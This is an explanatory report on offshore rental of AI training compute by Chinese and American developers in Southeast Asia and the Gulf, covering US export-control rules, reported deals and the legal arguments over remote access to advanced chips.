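# Offshore access to frontier AI training compute in third countries

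## What offshore training compute is and how access to it is arranged

Offshore training compute is computing capacity that a developer uses to train AI models in a country that is home to neither the developer nor the chip supplier. Its two main forms are Chinese developers renting American-designed chips in Southeast Asian data centres and American developers building large sites in the Gulf.

Chinese use of offshore compute grew in response to US export controls on advanced chips, which began on 7 October 2022. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, widened them with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). As demand in China fell, data centres were built in nearby countries. The National Law Review (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers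 of AI chips, well above what the size of their economies would suggest. An investor quoted in The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* said that a customer in Shenzhen can log in to use Nvidia chips in Johor, in southern Malaysia.

### Why training can happen far from home

A finished AI model is a large file of numbers called weights. A training run sets these weights. Software feeds the model a batch of data, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats with the next batch, hundreds of thousands of times or more over weeks or months. Nearly all of this computation is multiplication and addition on large grids of numbers. An AI accelerator is a chip that does many of these calculations in parallel. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip originally developed for video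 games. A cluster is a large group of accelerators, often thousands, connected by a network fast enough for them to work as one machine. Inference is running a finished model to answer questions, with its weights fixed.

The accelerators in a training cluster exchange results at every step, so they normally stand in one building or a few neighbouring ones. The developer can be far away, because a command takes a fraction of a second to get from Shenzhen to Johor and no customer is waiting for a response. A training site can therefore go wherever there is electricity and a legal supply of chips. Inference for the public benefits more from being near users. Amazon, Microsoft and Google keep data centres abroad partly to shorten the delay for foreign users and partly to comply with foreign data laws, according to Business Today's *Trump threatens penalties to block US firms from building data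 centers abroad*.

Training and inference overlap more than the definitions suggest. Much recent training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at a problem, software scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. Writing those attempts is inference, so a training run can include a lot of it. A cluster can also train a model one month and serve customers with it the next. "Training compute" therefore describes how chips are being used, which can't be determined from the hardware alone.

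Before a remote training job, engineers at home collect and filter the data, convert it into tokens (short pieces of text, each stored as a number), and test the training code on a small cluster. Then they copy the data and code to storage beside the offshore chips. Text is easy to transfer. Fifteen trillion tokens, a large corpus, take up 60 terabytes at four bytes each, and a ten-gigabit-per-second line can move that in about thirteen hours. Video can run to thousands of terabytes, and carrying it on hard drives by plane may then be faster.

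Once the data is in place, the engineers log in over an encrypted connection, reserve machines through scheduling software, and test for faulty chips and cables. They then start the run and monitor it. The software periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that a chip failure sets the run back by hours rather than weeks. The operator's technicians replace broken parts, and the tenant may send a few of its own people for the opening weeks, when many of the faults appear. At the end, the engineers test the model and copy the weights home. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which the same line can carry in less than half an hour.

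US law nearly put an obstacle at that last step. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have capped chip exports by country, also created an export classification for the weights of certain models. BIS never enforced the rule and deleted the classification in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so control now rests on the chips.

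### The five parties

Any such arrangement involves several parties. The tenant is the developer that uses the capacity. It supplies money, data, code and engineers, and takes away the trained model's weights. The operator owns or runs the data centre and supplies the building, power, cooling, technicians and often the chips. The chip vendor, usually Nvidia, sells the hardware, frequently through a server maker, and continues to supply software updates and replacement parts. The host state provides land, a grid connection and permits, and its laws apply to the site.

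Permission comes from the supplier state, which in practice is the United States, even though factories in Taiwan make most of the chips. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS applies, contain a foreign direct product rule that places certain goods made abroad with American technology under US control. For advanced chips that rule applies worldwide, and Morrison Foerster points out that BIS kept this scope when it removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

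One party can fill two roles, as when a host government owns the operator. An American tenant in the Gulf is from the same country as its chip vendor, so its access to the machines depends on only one foreign government, the host's, whereas a Chinese tenant in Malaysia depends on both the Malaysian and US governments.

### Four ways to get access

Contracts for offshore compute seldom become public, so the account below of ownership, keys and courts describes ordinary commercial practice, and individual deals may differ.

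The simplest arrangement is for a developer to rent chips from a foreign cloud operator. The operator buys accelerators and installs them in a data hall that it owns or leases. When a developer asks for a certain number of chips for a certain number of months, the operator runs know-your-customer checks to establish who the developer is and who owns it. The two then sign a contract that fixes the type and number of chips, the price per chip-hour, a deposit and some guarantee of uptime, and the operator opens accounts so the developer can start work. The operator, or the lender that financed the chips, still owns them, and the operator controls physical access to the building.

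Control of the software depends on the type of service. In a "bare metal" rental, the tenant gets whole machines with administrator's rights, and the operator can see power draw and network traffic but ordinarily not the code. In a managed service, the operator also runs the lower layers of software. In both cases, the operator can switch the machines off. The contract determines how disputes are resolved, often by arbitration in a neutral seat such as Singapore.

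For years, US law mostly left this kind of rental alone. Chinese firms could not receive the chips but could rent capacity on them abroad, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes. The reasoning was that a cloud company ships nothing to its customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that the service of providing computing capacity "would not be subject to the EAR", as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS changed its position in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Remote Access Rule, which has required a licence for large volumes of such access since 19 November 2026.

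A developer that wants more capacity than any cloud company has available can become the main tenant of a campus that a local partner builds for it. The partner secures land and power, the developer contracts for most of the capacity years in advance, and the partner borrows against that contract to pay for construction. The chips arrive one hall at a time. Sometimes the partner buys them and charges for their use, and sometimes the developer or a financing company buys them and places them in the partner's halls. Who owns the chips matters most if the partner goes bankrupt, because its creditors can generally claim the partner's assets but not the developer's.

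The partner's guards control the gate, though a main tenant can usually negotiate for locked halls and its own cameras. The tenant's engineers run the software. Disputes over the service normally go to arbitration, and disputes over the land to local courts.

The size of a tenancy also affects its legal status. Since 2023 the EAR have required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere "for" a company headquartered in China. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS now maintains that this always included chips for a data centre in which such a company is the buyer or remotely uses more than half of the computing power. Under that interpretation, a Chinese developer renting a tenth of a hall has always been in a different legal position from one renting the whole hall, even if their contracts are similar. Many companies interpreted the rule more narrowly at the time.

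A developer can also own a data centre through a local subsidiary. It sets up a company in the host state, acquires a site, obtains permits and a power contract, imports the chips in the subsidiary's name and hires staff. The group owns the chips and controls all physical and digital access to them, but it is fully exposed to the host state's courts on tax, labour, land and electricity. The parent may be able to take a claim to international arbitration if the host state seizes the site and an investment treaty between the two countries allows it.

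US chip export rules classify a subsidiary by where its ultimate parent is headquartered, so the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese firm, like its parent, cannot import restricted chips without a licence. This is a large part of why Chinese developers rent compute. The same test favours American firms. A BIS rule of July 2026 allows several of them and their subsidiaries to receive advanced chips in the United Arab Emirates without a licence. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) connects this provision to the firms' data-centre building there.

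That rule came out of the remaining kind of arrangement, in which two governments agree on a framework and companies build under it. Washington and Abu Dhabi announced theirs in May 2025, and Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes it as a commitment to deepen cooperation in technology. Permission for chips followed fourteen months later. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a shipment is exempt from the licence requirement only if the final recipient and every end user appear on a list. The list includes Emirati government agencies, certain American companies and two Emirati AI companies. The two Emirati companies must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to stay on the list. Anyone else can ask BIS to be added.

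Under a framework, a company still gets compute through a lease or a subsidiary, and that arrangement determines who owns the chips and who controls access to them. The framework adds a condition on who may take part and changes where complaints go. Such agreements rarely give a company grounds to sue. Instead, the governments consult each other, and a firm that wants a place on the list applies to BIS. The agency issued the July rule without a notice-and-comment period, as the export-control statute allows, and could presumably shorten the list in the same way.

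In all four arrangements, BIS and the American courts handle alleged breaches of US export rules, whatever law the parties chose for their contract.

### The vocabulary of export control

An export is a shipment from the United States to another country, a reexport is a shipment of the item from one foreign country to another, and a transfer (in-country) is a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country. If a server goes from California to Singapore, then to a data centre in Johor, and the Johor company sells it to a neighbour, the three steps are an export, a reexport and a transfer. A transfer can occur without the chips moving. WilmerHale cites BIS's statement that a switch from a permitted use to a prohibited one counts as a transfer. On this basis BIS, a US agency, claims authority over a Malaysian operator's choice of customers.

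A licence is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a transaction. A licence exception in the regulations allows transactions that would otherwise need a licence to proceed without an application if they meet certain conditions. The outcome of an application depends heavily on whether BIS reviews it under a presumption of denial, where the default is refusal, or case by case. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, but exporting them there still requires a licence.

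An item's destination, recipient or end use can trigger the need for a licence. The EAR sort destinations into Country Groups. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) puts their number at 22. Group A:5 contains close partners and has the most generous licence exceptions. The UAE's move into A:5 in July 2026 widened the exceptions but left the licence requirements in place, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), which corrected press reports that licensing had ended. BIS continued to enforce the licence requirement for advanced chips against every recipient in the UAE not on its list.

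The Entity List names organisations to which exporters may not send specified goods without a licence, wherever those organisations are. In October 2023, BIS added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, thirteen entities in all, and foundries then needed a licence to send them chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

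An end-use control depends on what the item will be used for. It applies when the exporter has "knowledge" of a prohibited use, which under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability of that use, so a seller cannot protect itself by declining to ask. End-use controls also override other permissions, so even the companies on the UAE list remain subject to them.

The regulations measure computing power in total processing performance, or TPP. The National Law Review gives the formula as twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, times the bit length of the numbers. Nvidia's H100 performs about 495 trillion such operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800 (officially 15,832). The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000. The TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual figures, so the Remote Access Rule's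 threshold of 12 million corresponds to 758 H100s or 334 B200s. TPP is a crude measure for training because it counts peak arithmetic and ignores memory and networking, which often determine how fast a real run goes, but a regulator can calculate it from a data sheet.

An executive order of 29 September 2026 told US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term has the same scope as the existing statutory definition of AI, and the order does not change older documents. The "advanced SI semiconductors" in the Remote Access Rule are therefore ordinary AI chips, and the term does not imply superhuman intelligence.

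## The Chinese developers' case for renting chips abroad

Chinese developers who rent chips abroad defend the practice using the export rules' own definitions. Exports, reexports and transfers all involve items, meaning goods, software and technology. A tenant in Beijing who logs in to a server in Malaysia receives no item. The operator owns the chips and keeps them in its own data center, and the tenant pays for a service.

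BIS reasoned the same way for years in the cloud-computing guidance that WilmerHale quotes. In August 2026 the Chinese business magazine Caijing applied the same reasoning to the rentals in *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (roughly, "Chinese companies face rising risk in using Southeast Asian computing power"). It argued that US authorities have little ground to punish a customer that only submits jobs online to a data centre that bought its Nvidia chips lawfully and kept them.

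Companies on every side of these deals have defended them by citing compliance with regulations. INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that builds AI for finance and health, told The Wall Street Journal that it does no research with military applications and complies with US export controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. Vikram Sinha, chief executive of the Indonesian telecoms company that hosts INF's chips, said that American and Chinese customers face the same regulation and that his company supports any customer that clears it. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* reports that Nvidia called a much larger rental by ByteDance, TikTok's owner, legal as long as the operator built the cluster in compliance with US controls.

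The argument is strongest for a developer that rents a modest share of a data centre that would exist without it. It weakens as the tenant's share grows, and weakens further if the operator bought the chips after signing that tenant, because the purchase then looks much like one made on the tenant's behalf. Most of the large reported deals are of this kind.

### Beijing's position

Tenants say they complied with American rules. The Chinese government objects more broadly that those rules should not govern a deal between a Chinese company and a Malaysian one.

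In June 2026, after the US Commerce Department moved against what it called chip-related loopholes, Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson He Yongqian accused Washington of repeatedly abusing export controls in the name of national security, according to *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. On 22 July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, of using a cluster of Nvidia chips in Thailand to get around the controls. The Chinese foreign ministry replied the next day that China opposes turning technology and trade into political tools. The reply did not mention the Thai cluster, according to Caijing's account of it.

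Two Chinese ministries responded on 17 November, the day after BIS filed the Remote Access Rule. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry calling the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". "Long-arm jurisdiction" is Beijing's usual phrase for a state applying its law outside its own territory. The commerce ministry came closer to defending the rentals themselves. It complained that Washington was interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and that the rule departed from what the two heads of state had agreed, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if the US persisted but named none.

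None of these statements includes an argument that the rentals complied with the EAR. They have some force as a complaint about jurisdiction, since a deal between a Chinese tenant and a Malaysian operator may involve no American party. But they are of little practical use to the tenant, because the operator needs American permission for its next shipment of chips whichever government has the better argument about jurisdiction.

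### Training abroad, running models at home

Chinese industry calls the practice 外训内推, or "train outside, infer inside". Data-centre professionals told Caijing that many AI companies had settled on it as a compromise, sending heavy training jobs to data centres overseas and serving their users from data centres in China. One of the professionals had spent the previous year or two helping Chinese companies inspect sites in Southeast Asia.

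China has plenty of low-end and mid-range computing capacity but a persistent shortage of the high-end kind that very large training runs need, according to experts consulted by Caijing. The industry ministry counted 2,185 exaflops of AI computing power at the end of June 2026 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second), and the country's data centres had filled only 71.4% of their rack space on average. The shortage affects inference less, because a copy of a finished model needs comparatively few chips and a company can serve users from many small clusters of different types.

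Domestic chips do not yet meet Chinese demand. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* puts Chinese supply in 2026 at up to 3.5 million chips, about a million of them made overseas, against demand far above five million. Poe Zhao, an analyst quoted in The Korea Times, said that training on Chinese chips usually takes more time and engineering.

US export controls pushed Chinese developers to train abroad. According to VOI's *Chinese Tech Giants Divert AI Model Training Abroad To Access Nvidia Chips* (2025), two people familiar with the operations told the Financial Times that training moved offshore faster after April 2025, when Washington restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), which relays the same report, says that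 Alibaba and ByteDance were among these companies and trained on H20 servers in Southeast Asia. At least some of the early offshore work therefore used the chip that the companies could no longer import. In November 2025 Washington also blocked a cut-down version of Blackwell, Nvidia's much faster next generation of chips, according to The Decoder's *ByteDance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*.

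Chinese developers usually, but not always, train models abroad and run them at home because chips are scarce. Moonshot has discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe to run its models for users, according to Tom's Hardware.

### Who stands in between, and on what terms

A Chinese tenant rarely deals with Nvidia. A server maker builds Nvidia's chips into machines, and an operator rents them out. The operator may be a telecoms company, a large American cloud company or a "neocloud", a newer type of firm that mainly rents out AI chips. Investors are sometimes involved too. Adam Ooi, a director at a Malaysian family office, put $5 million into a fund that signed up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia, then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a Malaysian data centre. He told Huang and Lin (2025), in *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, that the fund's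 pitch was to "move fast before the rules tighten up".

Operators tend to find a customer before they buy the chips, since a signed lease helps them borrow the purchase price. This lets small operators take on very large orders. Aolani, founded in late 2023 and held through the Cayman Islands, had been leasing H100 servers in Malaysia to ByteDance since February 2025 and owned roughly $100 million of hardware. In early 2026 it was planning a 500-rack cluster for ByteDance with 36,000 Blackwell chips, costing about $2.5 billion. Initial payments had reportedly been made, though Tom's Hardware found it unclear who was funding the rest. ByteDance was also considering a cluster of more than 7,000 chips in Indonesia.

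Racks of this type draw about 120 kilowatts each, so 500 of them would need about 60 megawatts before cooling, most of the 80 megawatts that Aolani had committed to in Malaysia for 2026. In October 2026 the company signed letters of intent for another 500 megawatts, with operations to begin in the second half of 2027, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026). A letter of intent is a weaker commitment than a lease. Aolani said the new sites would serve global cloud companies and local demand.

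Tencent, the owner of WeChat, leases chips from several operators. It reportedly took most of the first batch at Datasection, a Japanese company, for three years with optional extensions. Datasection's contracts, largely with one customer, came to more than $1.2 billion and covered a significant portion of 15,000 Blackwell chips, according to a summary on the brokerage site Webull. If the money bought all 15,000 chips for three years, the price was about $3 per chip-hour, and if it bought fewer, the price was higher. Tom's Hardware also reports that Tencent is leasing 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia from the American company Oracle. Nscale, a British neocloud, would supply another 6,000 chips in Indonesia, and its leases with Chinese firms total about $3 billion, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). That site relies on a single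 Financial Times report and labels the item a rumour.

Terms had begun to worsen for Chinese tenants before the law changed. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had verbally told the cloud companies it works with around the world to sell no more than 49% of their services to Chinese customers. Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied this. According to Tom's Hardware's account of the report, existing leases were exempt but new ones had to comply. One Singapore-based group said it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the US. A source told CNBC about a proposal for Moonshot to pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer would.

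### One rental from chip purchase to trained model

The best-documented chain of purchases led to INF Tech's rental in Jakarta, and The Wall Street Journal traced it in November 2025. It began in California, where Nvidia sold chips to Aivres, a server maker. Inspur, a Chinese company that Washington blacklisted in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers, owns a third of Aivres's parent, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*... Because Aivres is an American company, the blacklisting did not stop Nvidia from supplying it.

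Aivres then found a customer, INF, to use the racks it wanted to sell to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, the Indonesian telecoms company that Sinha runs. INF's founder, Qi Yuan, is a Chinese-born American citizen who also heads an AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai. Fudan's representatives reportedly joined the negotiations, but only INF signed.

With that contract in place, Indosat bought 32 of Nvidia's GB200 racks, each holding 72 Blackwell chips (2,304 in all), from Aivres for about $100 million. Fudzilla's *China taps Nvidia kit through a maze of middlemen* dates the sale to mid-2024. This was presumably when Indosat placed the order, because Nvidia was not yet shipping these racks in volume, and the servers were being installed at Indosat's Jakarta site in October 2025. The racks went to Jakarta, and INF, in Shanghai, acquired the use of them, so PC Gamer's statement that the chips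 "made their way to China" is wrong on the facts PC Gamer itself reports.

No step in this chain needed a destination-based licence, because BIS began requiring one for Indonesia only in November 2026. INF, Indosat and Fudan were not on the Entity List, and the lawyers the Journal consulted considered the deal legal. Today the same deal would be subject to two licence requirements, one for shipping the racks to Indonesia and one for their use. The 32 racks total about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the Remote Access Rule's threshold.

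Huang and Lin describe how another Chinese developer, which they do not name, used rented servers in Malaysia. In early March 2025 four of its engineers flew there from Beijing with fifteen hard drives each. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. The team had spent more than eight weeks at home preparing the data and adjusting the training program, because major changes would be hard once the data had left China. In Malaysia they loaded the data onto about 300 rented servers with advanced Nvidia chips, and they later carried home several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's weights.

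The engineers had carried the data in suitcases because they thought an internet transfer could take months. A ten-gigabit line would move 80 terabytes in about eighteen hours, so their estimate implies that they could count on closer to a hundred megabits a second between China and Malaysia. Developers with connections that slow still have to send people by plane to train models remotely.

### The rush of November 2026

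In early November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair. The New York Times reported that US authorities had concluded that the woman, a former executive of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, was a Chinese intelligence asset. China denies this, and Reuters could not verify it. Chinese AI companies expected the scandal to affect legislation, and AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters story of 12 November, describes how they responded.

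Reuters, citing three unnamed people, reported that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed internally whether to lock in overseas Nvidia capacity. It also reported that some companies had contacted data-centre operators about reservations, and that smaller labs had considered approaching the big providers in Southeast Asia. The story mentions no signed lease, so calling this a rush may overstate it.

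The companies feared the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give the Commerce Department authority over remote use of controlled technology. The House had passed it in January by 369 votes to 22, and the Senate had yet to act. If it became law, Chinese developers stood to lose their main way of using high-end chips without importing them. Traders in China's grey market reached a similar conclusion and began to stockpile restricted chips, which were already expensive there. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips that cost about $600,000 elsewhere sold for $2.8 million in China in October, according to Tom's Hardware.

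The companies foresaw the danger but expected it to come from the Senate, and BIS filed its own rule first, four days after the Reuters story. Reserving capacity early gave them little protection, because a data centre that already provides "significant" computing power to Chinese firms must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to continue.

### Where the claim of lawfulness fails

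Even Caijing, which considers most of the rentals lawful, lists conduct that broke US law before the new rule. A company on the Entity List or the Treasury's list of sanctioned persons could not rent controlled capacity overseas without permission. Tenants could not hide their real controller behind a shell company or give an operator false documents, and no one could move the chips into China.

The law was less clear-cut for firms on the Entity List than Caijing suggests. BIS's guidance treated providing computing power as a service outside the EAR, the regulations through which the Entity List works. The clearest breach would be shipping chips while knowing that a listed company would be their end user. The Treasury's list is stricter because it bars Americans from nearly all dealings, including services, with the people and companies on it.

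Hidden ownership is harder to dismiss as a fringe problem. The unnamed developer with the suitcases had first rented in Malaysia through a Singaporean subsidiary. In late 2024, as Nvidia and its vendors began stricter audits of end users, the data centre asked the developer to switch to a Malaysian entity, which both companies thought might draw less scrutiny. The developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors, owned by an offshore holding company. Huang and Lin report no false statement, and a local subsidiary is ordinary business practice. But by their account, its purpose was to attract less attention from the people responsible for identifying the user. Buyers of the chips themselves have used similar arrangements. Liu, in *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry*, describes a Malaysian broker who had an appliance company in eastern China set up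 a shell company to conceal its part in a $120 million order for 300 servers.

Prosecutors have brought one large case over moving the chips to China. In March 2026 they charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others with conspiring to divert servers there through a company in Southeast Asia that had bought about $2.5 billion worth. No court has convicted them. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used Blackwell chips that had passed inspection in lawful data centres abroad before smugglers dismantled them and shipped them to China. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Nvidia called the idea far-fetched. If the account is accurate, an inspection can confirm only that the chips were in the data centre on the day it took place.

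Aivres, which supplied INF's racks and was to supply ByteDance's, also appears in reports of diversion. It exported more than $3 billion in Blackwell servers to Southeast Asia, according to The New York Times' analysis of trade records. *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech*, a summary of that investigation in the Indian newspaper Eastern Mirror, says that the servers then went on to China. But it also describes a global network that supplies computing power to China's AI industry, which sounds more like remote rental, so it is hard to tell how many servers reached China.

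A rental with an unlisted tenant, honest paperwork and chips that stayed in place could still be challenged. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the 2023 licence requirement for chips sent abroad "for" a Chinese company left unclear whether it covered chips that the company only used remotely. BIS now reads it as covering a data centre's main user. In May 2025, according to Huang and Lin, the Commerce Department warned American companies to take steps to keep customers from using US chips to train Chinese AI models. Anyone who signed a large lease after that had reason to know that Washington objected.

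BIS's own lobbying for the Remote Access Security Act supports the tenants' case. WilmerHale reads it as a sign that the agency thought it needed a new statute to control remote use. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because agencies also seek legislation to remove doubt about powers they already claim.

Under the 2023 rule, the duty to get a licence falls on whoever ships or holds the chips, so a tenant can truthfully say that it imported nothing even if the shipment that served it needed a licence. That is only a partial defence, because the EAR also prohibit causing or aiding someone else's violation. Of the reported deals, ByteDance's with Aolani looks the most exposed on this point, because the planned cluster would have cost about 25 times as much as all the hardware Aolani then owned, and it is hard to see whom the chips were for if not ByteDance.

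## Washington's case for licensing remote access by Chinese developers

Washington argues that Chinese developers can train the same model on rented chips as on chips shipped to them. This is its response to developers who defend their rentals by saying that they never received any chips.

### Why a control on shipments falls short

Washington restricts advanced chips because of what Chinese developers could build with them. In its preamble to the Remote Access Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) named weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and sabotage, disinformation and the theft of algorithms. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reports a further concern, that advanced computing could upset the military balance between states. These risks don't depend on who owns the chips,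 because a developer that rents a cluster can train the same model as one that owns it, and can take the weights home. A licence requirement that covers only chip shipments therefore denies Chinese developers the hardware but not the models they could train on it.

A Chinese developer could rent Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Johor or Jakarta without any application, but one that went through the licensing process could hope only for less powerful chips, such as the H200, at home. The case-by-case review that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) opened in January for sales to China covers only chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. A Blackwell B200 has a TPP of about 36,000. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau says the new rule corrects this mismatch by bringing the treatment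 of remote access into line with the existing controls on shipment.

Any control on training has to work before the run ends, because once a Chinese developer has moved the model's weights from a cluster in Malaysia to Shenzhen, switching off the cluster does not take them back. Defenders of renting can argue that a rented chip is a weaker asset than an owned one, since the operator can switch it off, Washington can put pressure on the operator, and the tenant cannot stockpile the hardware for a future crisis. That is a good argument for inference, which needs working chips every day, but a poor one for training, which needs them only until the run ends.

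The claim that a shipment control "fails in its purpose" is right about training but exaggerated about the rest. The control still keeps the best chips out of the data centres in China from which developers serve most of their users, and it has pushed grey-market prices to several times the normal level. How much the failure matters depends on how much frontier training Chinese developers do offshore, which BIS's reasoning about dangerous uses does not settle.

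### The law from 2009 to 2026

In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a grid or cloud falls outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS wrote the opinion long before anyone trained large models in the cloud, and it still stood when the chip controls began in October 2022.

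Much of the present dispute is about the wording of the October 2023 rule, which took effect on 17 November of that year. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), the rule required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world "to or for any company" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. The summary described the purpose as stopping such firms from getting chips through their foreign subsidiaries and branches, and did not mention renting.

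The same rule extended the destination-based licence requirement to about 45 places, including Vietnam, Laos, Cambodia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but not Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or Thailand. Exporters could send a server to Johor, Malaysia, without a licence unless it was going to or for a Chinese company. If "for" did not cover renting, Chinese companies could rent servers there. The National Law Review dates Southeast Asia's rise as a place to buy computing services for China to this period.

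The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have closed this route by limiting the number of chips available offshore. It set a worldwide licence requirement, exempted 18 close allies, and for most other countries presumed approval only up to a national cap, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Capping the number of chips in Malaysia, for example, would also cap the computing power anyone could rent there. The rule's scheme for approving data centres in advance also covered cases where different companies own, guard and use the chips. Small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP per recipient per year, or about 1,700 H100s, were exempt.

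On 13 May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The announcement left more unclear than BIS seems to have intended, because the rule had restated older requirements alongside its new ones. Morrison Foerster notes that companies could not be sure which of the restated requirements still applied. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the announcement created an opening for shipments of advanced chips to Chinese companies outside China. BIS closed it on 31 May 2026 with guidance that it would enforce the licence requirement for companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had, or suppliers to stop servicing them. It is unclear how many chips had been shipped in the meantime.

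Congress was considering the question at the same time, and the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. That vote alone did not extend export controls to the cloud, although *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026), written after it, described them as already applying there. According to WilmerHale, the bill had still not become law on 18 November 2026. If it does not pass before that Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

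BIS announced the Remote Access Rule on 15 November. It is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, but companies must comply in the meantime. In the announcement, BIS made the odd remark that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

### What counts as too much computing power

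The core of the rule is a new section of the EAR, § 744.24. It requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips, servers containing them, and related software and technology when the sender has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to or for companies based in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. This includes companies whose ultimate parent is based there. The requirement applies to data centres in every foreign country, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

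The size of the threshold is easiest to see from what a tenant could train just below it. The 12 million TPP come to roughly 750 H100s. Suppose that each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak on 16-bit numbers, that the training run achieves 35% of that peak, and that it lasts 90 days:

750 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 90 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. A tenant at the threshold could therefore do about a tenth of a GPT-4 run in three months and the whole run in around two and a half years.

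The 35% and the 90 days are assumptions, and the result changes in proportion to both. The choice of chip hardly matters, since TPP adjusts for it. The number format matters more, because a developer that trains on 8-bit numbers can get up to twice as many operations from the same TPP. Even then, a cluster at the threshold would provide far less compute than the leading models of 2023 needed, and it would be much smaller than the clusters Chinese firms have been negotiating for. ByteDance's planned 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia come to about 1.3 billion TPP, 108 times the threshold. On the assumptions above, that cluster could complete ten training runs the size of GPT-4's in 90 days.

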